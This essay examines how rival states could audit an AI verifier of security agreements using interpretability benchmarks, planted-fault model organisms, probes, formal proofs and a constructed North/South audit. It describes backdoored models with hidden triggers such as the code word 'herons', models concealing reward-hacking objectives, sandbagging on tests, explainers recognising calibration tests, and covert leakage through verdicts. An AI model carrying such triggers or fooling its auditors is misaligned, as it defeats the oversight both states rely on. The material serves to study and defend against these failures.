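Compiled models are unrealistically tidy, though. Most of their weights are zero, and each concept has its own place in the activation, so an explainer could do well on them and still fail on a real model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to carry out known circuits. During training, they copied activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and penalised the network when its output differed from the one the circuit would give.

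Patching only the components in the circuit leaves a loophole. Suppose component A should compute 3x + 2 by itself, but component B also adds x and component C subtracts it again. The answer is always right, and every patch of A has the predicted effect, yet B and C are doing work that the known circuit doesn't mention. To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also patched the components outside the circuit and added the penalty

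Σ Loss(y_b, output on b with V patched from s),

where b and s are two inputs, y_b is the right answer for b, and V is a component outside the circuit. If x is 2 in b and 5 in s, patching B changes the answer from 8 to 11. The penalty trains this behaviour away.

The result was 86 small models, including one for a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. On 16 of them, a circuit-finding method called ACDC clearly beat another called subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons using circuits that people had traced had found little difference. But subnetwork probing depends on gradients, and these models' gradients were unusually small, so the training method may have put it at a disadvantage. Setting components to zero also revealed some effects outside the supposed circuits, so even those circuits may not be completely right.

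Each of these models runs a single small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues treat them as a minimum test, reasoning that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results on a large model. Passing is much weaker evidence about how a method will perform on a large model.

### Models with planted faults

Model organisms are far more realistic, because they are complete language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams audit a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to get high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend. Three of the four teams found the objective without being told what it was. People can therefore uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to measure how reliably, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

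Auditors' success also depends on their access to the model. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with black-box access, who saw only what the models wrote, couldn't identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

People can't play such a game twice, since they know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore tested an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Each was then trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.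 A language model judged whether any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many opening passages and showing the agent how the audited model continued them. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. They sometimes misled the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have.

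Across all the tools, average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An explainer's detection rate in a test like this therefore applies only to the kind of fault tested and the way it was planted.

One of the behaviours is close to what the states fear, which is a verifier that favours one of them. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this behaviour, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training. A verifier might reveal a code phrase in the same way if the training that planted the phrase had also taught it to imitate the records containing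 the phrase.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of a smaller Llama model with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Recovery varied widely by type of bias and was highest for race, lower for gender and lowest for age. When the auditing agent had no access to the internals, its success correlated with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). A state that tampered with a verifier would presumably train it not to mention the bias.

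Testers can also use recorded facts as known answers, as Bazzani and Mossing did with bloggers' ages and the dates of old books. They tracked how natural language autoencoders (NLAs) scored during training. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds, but the book-dating score later fell, even though the NLAs kept getting better at rebuilding activations. Auditors should therefore test the exact version of the explainer they will use, on the kind of question they will ask.

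### Probes, controls and human graders

Some checks don't need a specially built model. A linear probe computes

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the verifier's activation and training chooses the weights w and the number b. The training needs labelled examples, and people can supply the labels. Inspectors could count the chips at a sample of sites and mark which records are false. If an explainer then describes an activation as showing nothing unusual while the probe indicates a violation, the auditors know where to look.

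Probes can mislead too. An activation of 4,096 numbers leaves so much freedom that a probe can almost always sort 2,000 records perfectly into any two groups, however arbitrary. Auditors should therefore judge a probe only on records that it hasn't trained on, and compare it with two controls:

- For a shuffled-label control, they assign the labels to records at random and train the probe again. If 90% of the records are compliant, this probe will still score about 90% by calling nearly everything compliant. A real probe that scores 92% has then learned very little.
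- For a random-network control, they train the probe on activations from a copy of the verifier with random weights. If it does as well as the real one, it is probably picking up words in the record, and its success is no evidence about what the verifier has worked out. Labels for random networks scored well for much the same reason.

Activation verbalizers need a similar control, in which auditors swap the activations of different records before asking their questions. Suppose a verbalizer reports a forgery for 70% of activations from forged records and 65% of activations from genuine ones. Most of its answers must then come from the question or from its own biases.

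People can also grade a random sample of the explainer's descriptions against the measured activations and the results of interventions. The grading should be blind, so auditors could mix in descriptions that belong to other activations without telling the graders which ones they are. If the graders accept 95% of the explainer's descriptions but also 60% of the mismatched ones, they are probably responding to fluent writing, and their approval is weak evidence that a description is accurate. The auditors should draw the sample after the explainer has finished, so that it can't take more care over the descriptions that people will check.

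### How many planted faults are enough

The 3/n bound for a verifier that passes every behavioural test also applies to an explainer that finds all n planted faults, provided that the tests are independent. Thirty successes in a row therefore allow a miss rate of about 10%, and 300 allow about 1%. A single miss raises the bound by more than half. The table gives exact values, including those for the numbers of behaviours and models in AuditBench:

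| Planted faults | Bound on the miss rate if the explainer finds them all | Bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With 56 models and 16 runs on each, AuditBench gives 896 runs per set of tools. If those runs were independent, a perfect score would put the miss rate below 0.4%. But if success depends mainly on which behaviour the model has, the runs amount to only 14 separate tests, one per behaviour, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to 19%.

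The test also needs models without planted faults. Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and wrong guesses aren't penalized, so the agent's success rate doesn't measure how often it would report a fault in a sound model. An explainer that reported every possible fault for every model would get a perfect score. The same formula applies to false alarms, so finding none on 30 clean models is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

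These bounds can go into the earlier calculation, in which the states began with a 20% suspicion and a sound verifier passed 95% of the time. If the explainer misses 1% of bad verifiers, a pass reduces the suspicion to 0.3%. But if one in ten of the faults a state might plant are of a kind the test left out, and the explainer misses all of those, a pass reduces the suspicion only to 2.8%. Testing with 3,000 planted faults instead of 300 would reduce it only to 2.6%. The states would gain more from testing with new kinds of fault than from testing with more of the same kind.

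### From planted faults to a real verifier

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant it by training the model briefly on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may change only a small, readable part of the model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that such changes can be very visible. They studied models that hide a secret word, 20 made from each of four original models. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to an NLA's verbalizer, which named the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt.

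Clumsy planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues took 80 models with hidden decision rules from an earlier collection and replanted the rules with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The rules became easier to recover with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities improved most. The pattern was mixed in their medical models. Among those with a racial bias, the more capable models revealed more about the bias, but among those with a gender bias, the models that were better at conversation revealed less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that testers can't correct for planting by adding a fixed margin to the miss rate.

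Wang and colleagues recommend making the models more realistic by blending the altered weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_altered.

In one model with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while the model's other behaviour moved back towards the original.

This objection is weaker for an AI verifier, because the fault that the states fear most would be planted. The states should worry more that one of them would hide a fault better than researchers do. Each state could have its engineers plant faults as skilfully as they can and check whether the explainer finds them. However, a state that meant to cheat would keep its best method out of the test.

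FIND, InterpBench and AuditBench are all public, so an explainer may also have seen the test in its training data, just as Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit. An agent that had learned AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours could submit any ten of them as its guesses and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without investigating anything, whereas the best tool reached 58.0%.

Testers can avoid this by making new cases after freezing the explainer's weights. A program generates most of FIND's functions, so it can produce new ones with new exceptions, and Tracr can compile a newly written program. For planted faults, each state could seal its answers before the test by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that neither could change them later. An explainer would still have some advantage if it knew what sort of fault researchers tend to plant.

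Finally, an explainer that recognises a calibration test could answer honestly during the test and still mislead the auditors about the verifier. The models in AuditBench would be easy to recognise, since each one's system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4, a fictitious model. A better test would plant the faults in copies of the verifier, mix these with unaltered copies, and have the explainer examine them all in the same way. An NLA may not need retraining for each copy, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs could read lightly altered versions of their original models, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest of the four models.

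This works only if the explainer can't tell the altered copies from the original, which testers can check in advance. Wang and colleagues had a language model try to distinguish an altered model's reasoning from the original's. The 80 models from the earlier collection averaged only 46.7% before retraining, on a scale where 100% means the language model can't tell the two apart. An explainer would probably notice such copies.

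An explainer that mislabels only the feature for "herons" could find all 300 planted faults without recognising that it was being tested. The 1% bound would be correct as an average over faults like the planted ones, but the explainer would miss the "herons" fault every time. The testers would catch this only if they happened to plant the same phrase, so the states also need an explainer that could not have been altered by whoever planted "herons".

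## Proofs and calculations from the weights

An explainer that somebody may have altered can still be useful if a simple program can check its output. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but if the explainer gives 83 and 97, anyone can check them with one multiplication. A simple program can also check a mathematical proof, so if an AI could prove from the AI verifier's weights that the verifier has some property, the two states wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the proof.

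### Finding a proof and checking it

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing proofs, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that proof assistants suit language models, because the models are good at proposing plausible proofs and the kernel rejects the wrong ones. If the kernel accepts a proof from a hostile AI, that proof is as valid as anyone else's, so the critic's complaint that nothing else checks the AI's reports doesn't apply.

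The states would still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for both states' engineers to read, and each state can write its own. The states can use Wheeler's double-compiling to check whether the compiler that builds it has been tampered with.

They would also have to trust the statement the AI proved. Suppose it is "for every valid record that lists more than 1,000 chips, the verdict is a violation", and a slip in the definition of "valid" means no record qualifies. The statement is then true whatever the verifier does, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the error, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

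Finally, a proof concerns a formal model of the verifier, which can differ from the program the states run on real chips. Proofs often treat weights and activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, and rounding could change a verdict that was nearly a tie. A proof can allow a margin for rounding, but it can't cover weights swapped afterwards or a fault in the software that feeds records to the verifier, so the states would have to check for those separately.

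### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a model makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward network, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on every model. They also tested the approach on 604 models that worked with lists of other lengths.

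Each strategy consists of a program C and a mathematical argument that, for any weights θ,

C(θ) ≤ accuracy of the model with weights θ.

The argument has to be established only once. Running C on a model's weights then gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C needs.

Brute force requires no understanding of how the model works. A program runs the model on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible lists and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations.

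To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied how one of the models works. Its attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the list hardly matters.

One of the shorter strategies checks only lists with at most three different numbers. The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers it reads. In the list (12, 50, 7, 30), roughly speaking, a mixture of 12 and 7 therefore can't push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the model answers 50 on every list made from 50, 12 and a final 30, and on every list made from 50, 7 and a final 30, it must also answer 50 on this one. The program then has at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of largest, last and third number to check, and it assumes the worst-case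 order for each.

Still shorter strategies look at two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. Averaged over the 151 models, the results were:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion (2⁴⁷) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million (2²⁵) | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2.1 million (2²¹) | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, using less knowledge of the model | 2.1 million (2²¹) | 34.9% |

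At 100 billion operations a second, brute force takes 23 minutes for lists of four numbers, and the three-number proof takes a third of a millisecond. The researchers' formulas show the number of operations growing with the list length k as 64ᵏ⁺¹ · k for brute force and as k² for the three-number proof. For lists of ten numbers, brute force would take about 7.7 million years and the three-number proof about two milliseconds, though the proof's guarantee might be weaker than for four.

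The proofs in the last two rows of the table differ in whether they use one insight about the model. Suppose two components contribute to the score of the right answer. For some numbers the first adds 6 and the second subtracts 5, and for others it is the other way round, so the total is always 1. A proof that takes the worst case of each component separately gives a lower bound of −10, which guarantees nothing. If the prover knows that the second component depends almost entirely on the number it shares with the first, the proof can combine them before taking the worst case, which gives a lower bound of 1. Combining them doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

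*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A false explanation leaves more of the model unaccounted for, which lowers the bound but doesn't make it invalid. The states could therefore accept an explanation from an explainer they suspect, since at worst it would waste their time. Causal scrubbing offers less protection because it fills the unexplained parts with random values, whereas a proof assumes the most harmful ones. But a low bound doesn't show that the explanation is false, because there may be a better proof that nobody has found.

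These theorems guarantee only average accuracy, which isn't enough for an AI verifier. With a guarantee of 95.31%, the model could still be wrong on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists. To rule out a rare code phrase, the states would need a theorem that holds for every record.

### Larger networks and narrower claims

Researchers have verified larger networks by proving much less about them. According to Gross and colleagues, most earlier work concerns local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every input close to a particular input. A common technique is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If any positive value means "stop sign", the network answers "stop sign" for every input in those ranges.

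An annual competition compares the tools on standard hardware. The 2025 contest had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest again compared speed and scalability, according to its organisers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A long-standing benchmark is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The tools can also handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to a single image.

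The states could use brute force to prove a comparably narrow claim about the AI verifier, that no extra word at one particular place changes its verdict on one particular record. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 runs a second, trying every token takes about eight minutes. If the record contains an obvious violation and "herons" works as a code word at that place, the search will find it. But trying every pair of tokens would take 290 days, and every sequence of three about 40,000 years, so a state that expected this check would plant a longer phrase.

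### What the explanation leaves over

To establish a claim about every record, the states would need a short proof, and the parts of the model that nobody understands make one hard to find. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny models. A single pattern makes up almost all of the table that determines how much attention each number gets. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so replacing the table with it causes only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

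Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a million unexplained terms, each of which pushes the answer up or down by 0.001. If the terms are unrelated, their sum will typically be around 1 (√1,000,000 × 0.001), but if they all push the same way, it will be 1,000. A proof has to allow for 1,000 unless someone can prove that the terms don't line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, intelligible to people, why they don't. The worst case is plausible for a verifier that somebody has tampered with, because an attacker could make many small terms push toward "herons".

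The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models, to show how hard it is to explain a model completely. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of the model's 16 neurons do, but couldn't use this to estimate the model's accuracy well, partly because it had no way to handle the approximation errors.

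AI-written proofs might help with this. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that the best models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that researchers in formal methods and programming languages now routinely formalise their results in Lean or Rocq. Gross and colleagues had to devise their proof strategies themselves, but an AI could try many thousands, including some that no person could follow, since a kernel can check a proof that people can't understand. But if a property has no short proof, a better prover won't find one, and a long proof may take too much computation even to check. Progress on ordinary mathematics and software doesn't show whether the properties of a language model have short proofs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes an urgent need for principled ways to verify such models, and suggests starting with simpler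 machines whose behaviour is well understood.

### Estimates without proof

In its main project, ARC drops the requirement for proof and tries to calculate from a model's weights how often the model will do something, without running it on samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three conditions, each of which holds for one in a million inputs. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes roughly three million samples, while observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸.

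The calculation goes through the network layer by layer and keeps track of summary statistics called cumulants, which include averages, variances and covariances. Take a neuron that computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum inside has a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5, and the neuron's average output is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

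Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 0.01. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method has to approximate. Higher-order cumulants correct for the difference but require more computation.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this to feed-forward networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. It did even better on rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as N samples. Sampling is nearly useless for events that rare. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the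 researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

These networks were untrained and had random weights. Training can create relationships between activations that this method ignores, and a code phrase would depend on one of these relationships. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a similar example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team has tested ways of estimating rare outputs in language models with one to four layers, and methods that used the models' internals did better than simple sampling. For large trained networks, ARC expects the estimator to need "advice" about which relationships to track.

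Bad advice would do more damage here than a bad explanation does in a proof. *Competing with sampling* doesn't require the estimator to verify its advice, so advice that left out "herons" could produce a reassuring but wrong estimate. ARC's answer is to get the advice from an algorithm that monitors the model's training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code except what it outputs, and someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. Such scrambling would also defeat a search for compact proofs. Two states that wanted either kind of evidence should therefore insist on monitoring the verifier's training and refuse finished weights from the other side.

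In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. The riskier assumption is that finding an explanation for what a network does isn't much harder than training the network, and the director thinks this is less likely than not to be true.

### Deciding what to prove

Even if these technical problems were solved, the states would still have to define exactly what they want to prove. Gross and colleagues' method works for any property that has a formal definition, such as "the largest of four numbers", but "honest" has no such definition. An honest verifier reports what it has concluded about a record, but nobody can yet write down, in terms of weights and activations, what it means for the verifier to have concluded something. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the question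 of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. It also points out that it is technically hard to distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that makes its user think so.

The states could settle for a simpler theorem, such as one showing that every record listing more than 1,000 chips gets a verdict of "violation". But an ordinary program can apply a rule that exact, so the states don't need an AI for it. They want an AI verifier for questions that are hard to reduce to exact rules, such as whether a delivery note is forged.

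Some useful properties don't require a definition of compliance. For example, the states could try to prove that for every record r,

verdict(r) = verdict(r with the two states' names swapped).

This would rule out a verifier that favours one state by name, but not the code phrase. A record containing "herons" could pass under either name, and only the state that knows about the phrase would benefit.

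An AI could serve as the missing definition. *Competing with sampling* describes a "catastrophe detector" C that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and suggests building it from several copies of GPT-5. If M is the model and x is its input, the average of C(M(x)) has an exact mathematical meaning because C is a fixed program. In principle, someone could prove that this average is below one in a billion.

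That theorem would limit only how often the detector flags a verdict. If the detector shares the verifier's fault and approves every verdict on records that mention "herons", C is 0 for all those records, and the theorem is true even though the verifier gives false verdicts. ARC accepts that a model smarter than its detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

An AI could also draft a formal definition from the text of the agreement. The states' lawyers and engineers could read and debate a definition of a few pages before anyone tried to prove anything. But if the definition contains a language model, it includes billions of weights that nobody can read, and the states would have to audit that model as well as the verifier.

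## What these checks can establish about an AI verifier of security agreements

Nobody can yet prove that an AI verifier is honest, so the two states have to decide how much to rely on the weaker checks. That depends on the job they give the verifier. Researchers have proposed AI systems for jobs ranging from enforcing a treaty for millions of years to answering one question about two sets of secret records.

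### Proposals for AI verifiers

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Unlike human institutions, which drift as their members change, software can compare its stored goals with backup copies and correct any errors. The argument assumes that the builders can give the AGI the goals they intend, which an audit would have to establish. The backups would also preserve any fault that somebody had planted.

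*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes a more modest job for AI. Two parties give their data to a capable model in a closed environment. The model can send out only a limited kind of answer, and it keeps no memory afterwards. Cryptography can solve simple problems of this kind exactly, such as letting two millionaires learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. But its methods become impractical for large or complicated tasks, such as comparing two states' purchasing records. Using a model this way protects the secrets, but both parties still have to trust that its answer is correct.

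Two reports on verifying AI agreements rely mostly on people and hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors count chips, security cameras watch data centres, and whistleblowers report violations. AI has a smaller role, in which a "mutually trusted AI system" could evaluate one state's model without revealing the model to the other state. According to the report, this would be very useful for complex properties but requires favourable developments in AI. Secure chip environments could ensure that only code both sides had approved would run, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

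*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, none of which uses an AI model as a judge. They are security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

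If the states added an AI verifier to these layers, the agreement wouldn't depend on it alone. Suppose the other layers catch 80% of violations, and the verifier misses 10%, independently of what the other layers miss. Then 2% of violations escape both. If someone has tampered with the verifier so that it misses everything, 20% escape, which is no worse than having no verifier. The danger is that the states would spend less on inspectors because of the verifier's clean reports.

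### Four separate claims

"This verifier can be trusted" combines several claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Outside auditors of AI companies already divide their work by claim. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subversion and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

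The states need evidence that their verifier detects violations, favours neither of them, has no hidden trigger, and reports what it finds. The table shows how the main checks bear on each claim. Known-answer tests include running the verifier on mock records with known violations and the explainer on models with planted faults.

| Check | Detects violations | Favours neither state | Has no hidden trigger | Reports what it finds | AI judgement that remains |
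|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Little evidence, since a concept can be present but unused | Suggest features to test | Very little evidence, since a rare trigger may have no feature or a false label | Suggest features to test | The wording of every label, though a program can help to score it |
| Activation verbalizers | Little evidence | Suggest what to test | Suggest what to test, but a clean description means little | May mention a conclusion that the verdict omits | Almost everything, until someone tests the claim |
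| Interventions | Show whether the verdict depends on the right evidence | Good evidence for the features and records tested | Can expose a trigger but not rule one out | Can show that some internal state is blocking a correct verdict | The choice of tests, unless auditors draw them at random |
| Known-answer tests | Good evidence if the mock records resemble real ones | Good evidence from paired records | A miss rate for the kinds of fault that testers planted | A probe can find violations that the verdict omits | Little, if people or programs set and mark the tests |
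| Proofs | Only for rules that people can state exactly | Could rule out favouritism by name | Would have to cover every record, which nobody can do for a large model | Nothing yet, for lack of a formal definition | None in the checking, though people must read the statement |

The verifier's competence is the easiest claim to test, and the one where interpretability helps least. People can hide violations in mock records and count how many the verifier reports. The main doubt is whether it does as well on real records, so auditors could repeat the test while suppressing any internal feature that represents "this is a test".

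Favouritism is also fairly easy to measure. Suppose auditors run 10,000 records twice, once under each state's name, and the verdict changes on 12 of them. If ten of the changes favour one state and two favour the other, a verifier with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. This calculation doesn't use a language model. But a verifier could also recognise a state by its language or its companies. Auditors would have to change those as well, and if they used a language model to translate the records, they would reintroduce AI judgement into the test.

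A verifier can also find a violation and fail to report it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a test in which a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose. Steering a single feature restored most of the accuracy, so the model could probably still work out the right answers.

Auditors can look for something similar in the verifier by training a linear probe on records with known violations. Suppose the verifier misses 50 violations in a new set of records, and the probe detects 40 of them. If the probe flags only 3% of compliant records, it would be expected to flag only one or two of the 50 by chance, so the verifier's activations evidently contained information about violations it missed. This doesn't prove that the verifier had concluded anything, but auditors now know which records to use for interventions.

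The claim that the verifier has no hidden triggers is the hardest to support because it covers every possible record. All five checks can help auditors find a trigger, but a failed search doesn't rule one out. An honest audit report would list the auditors' searches instead of stating that no trigger exists.

### A constructed audit by two rivals

The following audit is a constructed example, and its numbers are invented. Two rival states, North and South, have built a verifier together, and each brings an explainer that its own engineers trained. They proceed as follows:

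1. Both states record a cryptographic fingerprint of the verifier's weights, so that neither can change them later.
2. Each state runs its explainer on its own computers and keeps the results secret.
3. Each state turns its suspicions into accusations that a program can test. An accusation consists of a record, a change to that record or to one of the verifier's features, and the verdict that should follow.
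4. Both states test every accusation on their own computers. A single confirmed accusation stops the verifier from going into use.

Suppose North has planted the trigger "herons". South's explainer describes one feature as firing on repeated names and on "herons". South therefore submits a record with an obvious violation and predicts that adding "herons" will change the verdict to compliant. The verdict changes on both states' computers. North can't dismiss this result by calling South's explainer unreliable, because South used the explainer only to choose the test.

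To see what the opposed interests add, suppose South knows that it has planted nothing. It puts the chance that North has planted a trigger at 16% and the chance that the verifier has a serious unplanted fault at 4%. Each explainer catches 90% of the triggers that the rival state plants, none that its own state plants, and half of the unplanted faults. Because the explainers learned from much of the same public text, 45% of the unplanted faults get past both, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. A sound verifier passes each explainer's audit 95% of the time.

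The next table gives the chance, after each result, that the verifier is bad. It includes figures for an outsider, such as an allied state, who thinks there is an 8% chance that North planted a trigger and an 8% chance that South did.

| Who is judging | Before the audit | After a pass from North's explainer | After a pass from South's explainer | After a pass from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 20% | 19.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
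| The outsider | 20% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

A pass from North's explainer gives South almost no assurance, and the reverse is also true, so each state relies on its own explainer. The second explainer helps the outsider far more, because the outsider can reach 4.5% without trusting either state. That figure would not hold if North and South had secretly agreed to let each other cheat.

The states' opposed interests do little to expose faults that nobody planted. For example, both explainers and the verifier might have learned from public text that delivery notes with an official-looking stamp are usually genuine. All three would then overlook forgeries that carry the stamp. Both states would want to know about this fault, but their explainers would miss it. Even if each explainer caught every trigger planted by the rival state, the chance of a bad verifier after two passes would still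 be 2.4%.

Similar training data could also help North cheat. North might publish text that South's engineers later use for training, to teach South's explainer to overlook the trigger. If this worked half the time, South's explainer would catch only 45% of North's triggers, and the chance of a bad verifier after two passes would rise to 12.8%. South could reduce this risk by training its explainer only on text from before negotiations began, though the explainer might then work less well.

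Secrecy is another difficulty, because the record that exposes a fault may contain military information. Terms like those of Apollo's work at OpenAI could partly address this. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Rival states would probably argue over every removal, so it would be better to reproduce the fault on a mock record that both can see.

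### A narrower verifier

The states can also make the audit easier by limiting what the verifier can output. A 300-token report drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could carry up to about 4,700 bits of information (300 × log₂ 50,000), so a tampered verifier could hide one state's secrets in an ordinary-looking report to the other. If the verifier may answer only "compliant", "violation" or "needs inspection", each verdict carries at most 1.6 bits. A tampered verifier would then need at least 162 verdicts to leak a 256-bit encryption key, and it would have to choose them without regard to the evidence, which people might notice.

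Fixed answers also let a program read the result of an intervention, so auditors don't need a grader. If the states restart the verifier for every record, as in the closed environment that Shumailov and colleagues propose, what it reads in one record can't affect its verdict on another.

The states could go further by separating reading from judging. The model would read a delivery note and fill in a form with the number of chips, their serial numbers and the date. An ordinary program would then add up the chips and check the total against the cap. The explainer would only have to explain how the model reads a delivery note, not why the verifier considers a state compliant. Dingeto's training method would suit this verifier, since the states know in advance which facts the model must keep readable.

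People can also find errors in a form without an explainer. If "herons" makes the model write 900 chips instead of 9,000, anyone who compares the form with the note will see the mistake. But if the trigger appears in one note in 10,000, checking a random sample of 1,000 notes would find it only about 10% of the time. To catch such rare errors, the states could have a second, unrelated model fill in the same forms and let a program compare the entries, which it couldn't do with free-text explanations. Both models could still misread the same notes in the same way, but a code word planted in only one of them would produce a mismatch.

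The drawback is that a state could cheat in ways the form doesn't cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if states can verify a technical rule robustly, somebody still has to show that the rule serves its purpose. A form also can't show whether a delivery note is forged. The model could mark doubtful notes "needs inspection" and leave the decision to people, but if it marked half the notes, the inspectors would have to do most of the work that the states wanted the verifier to do.

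### How far interpretability can go

Researchers disagree about how much better these checks can become. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

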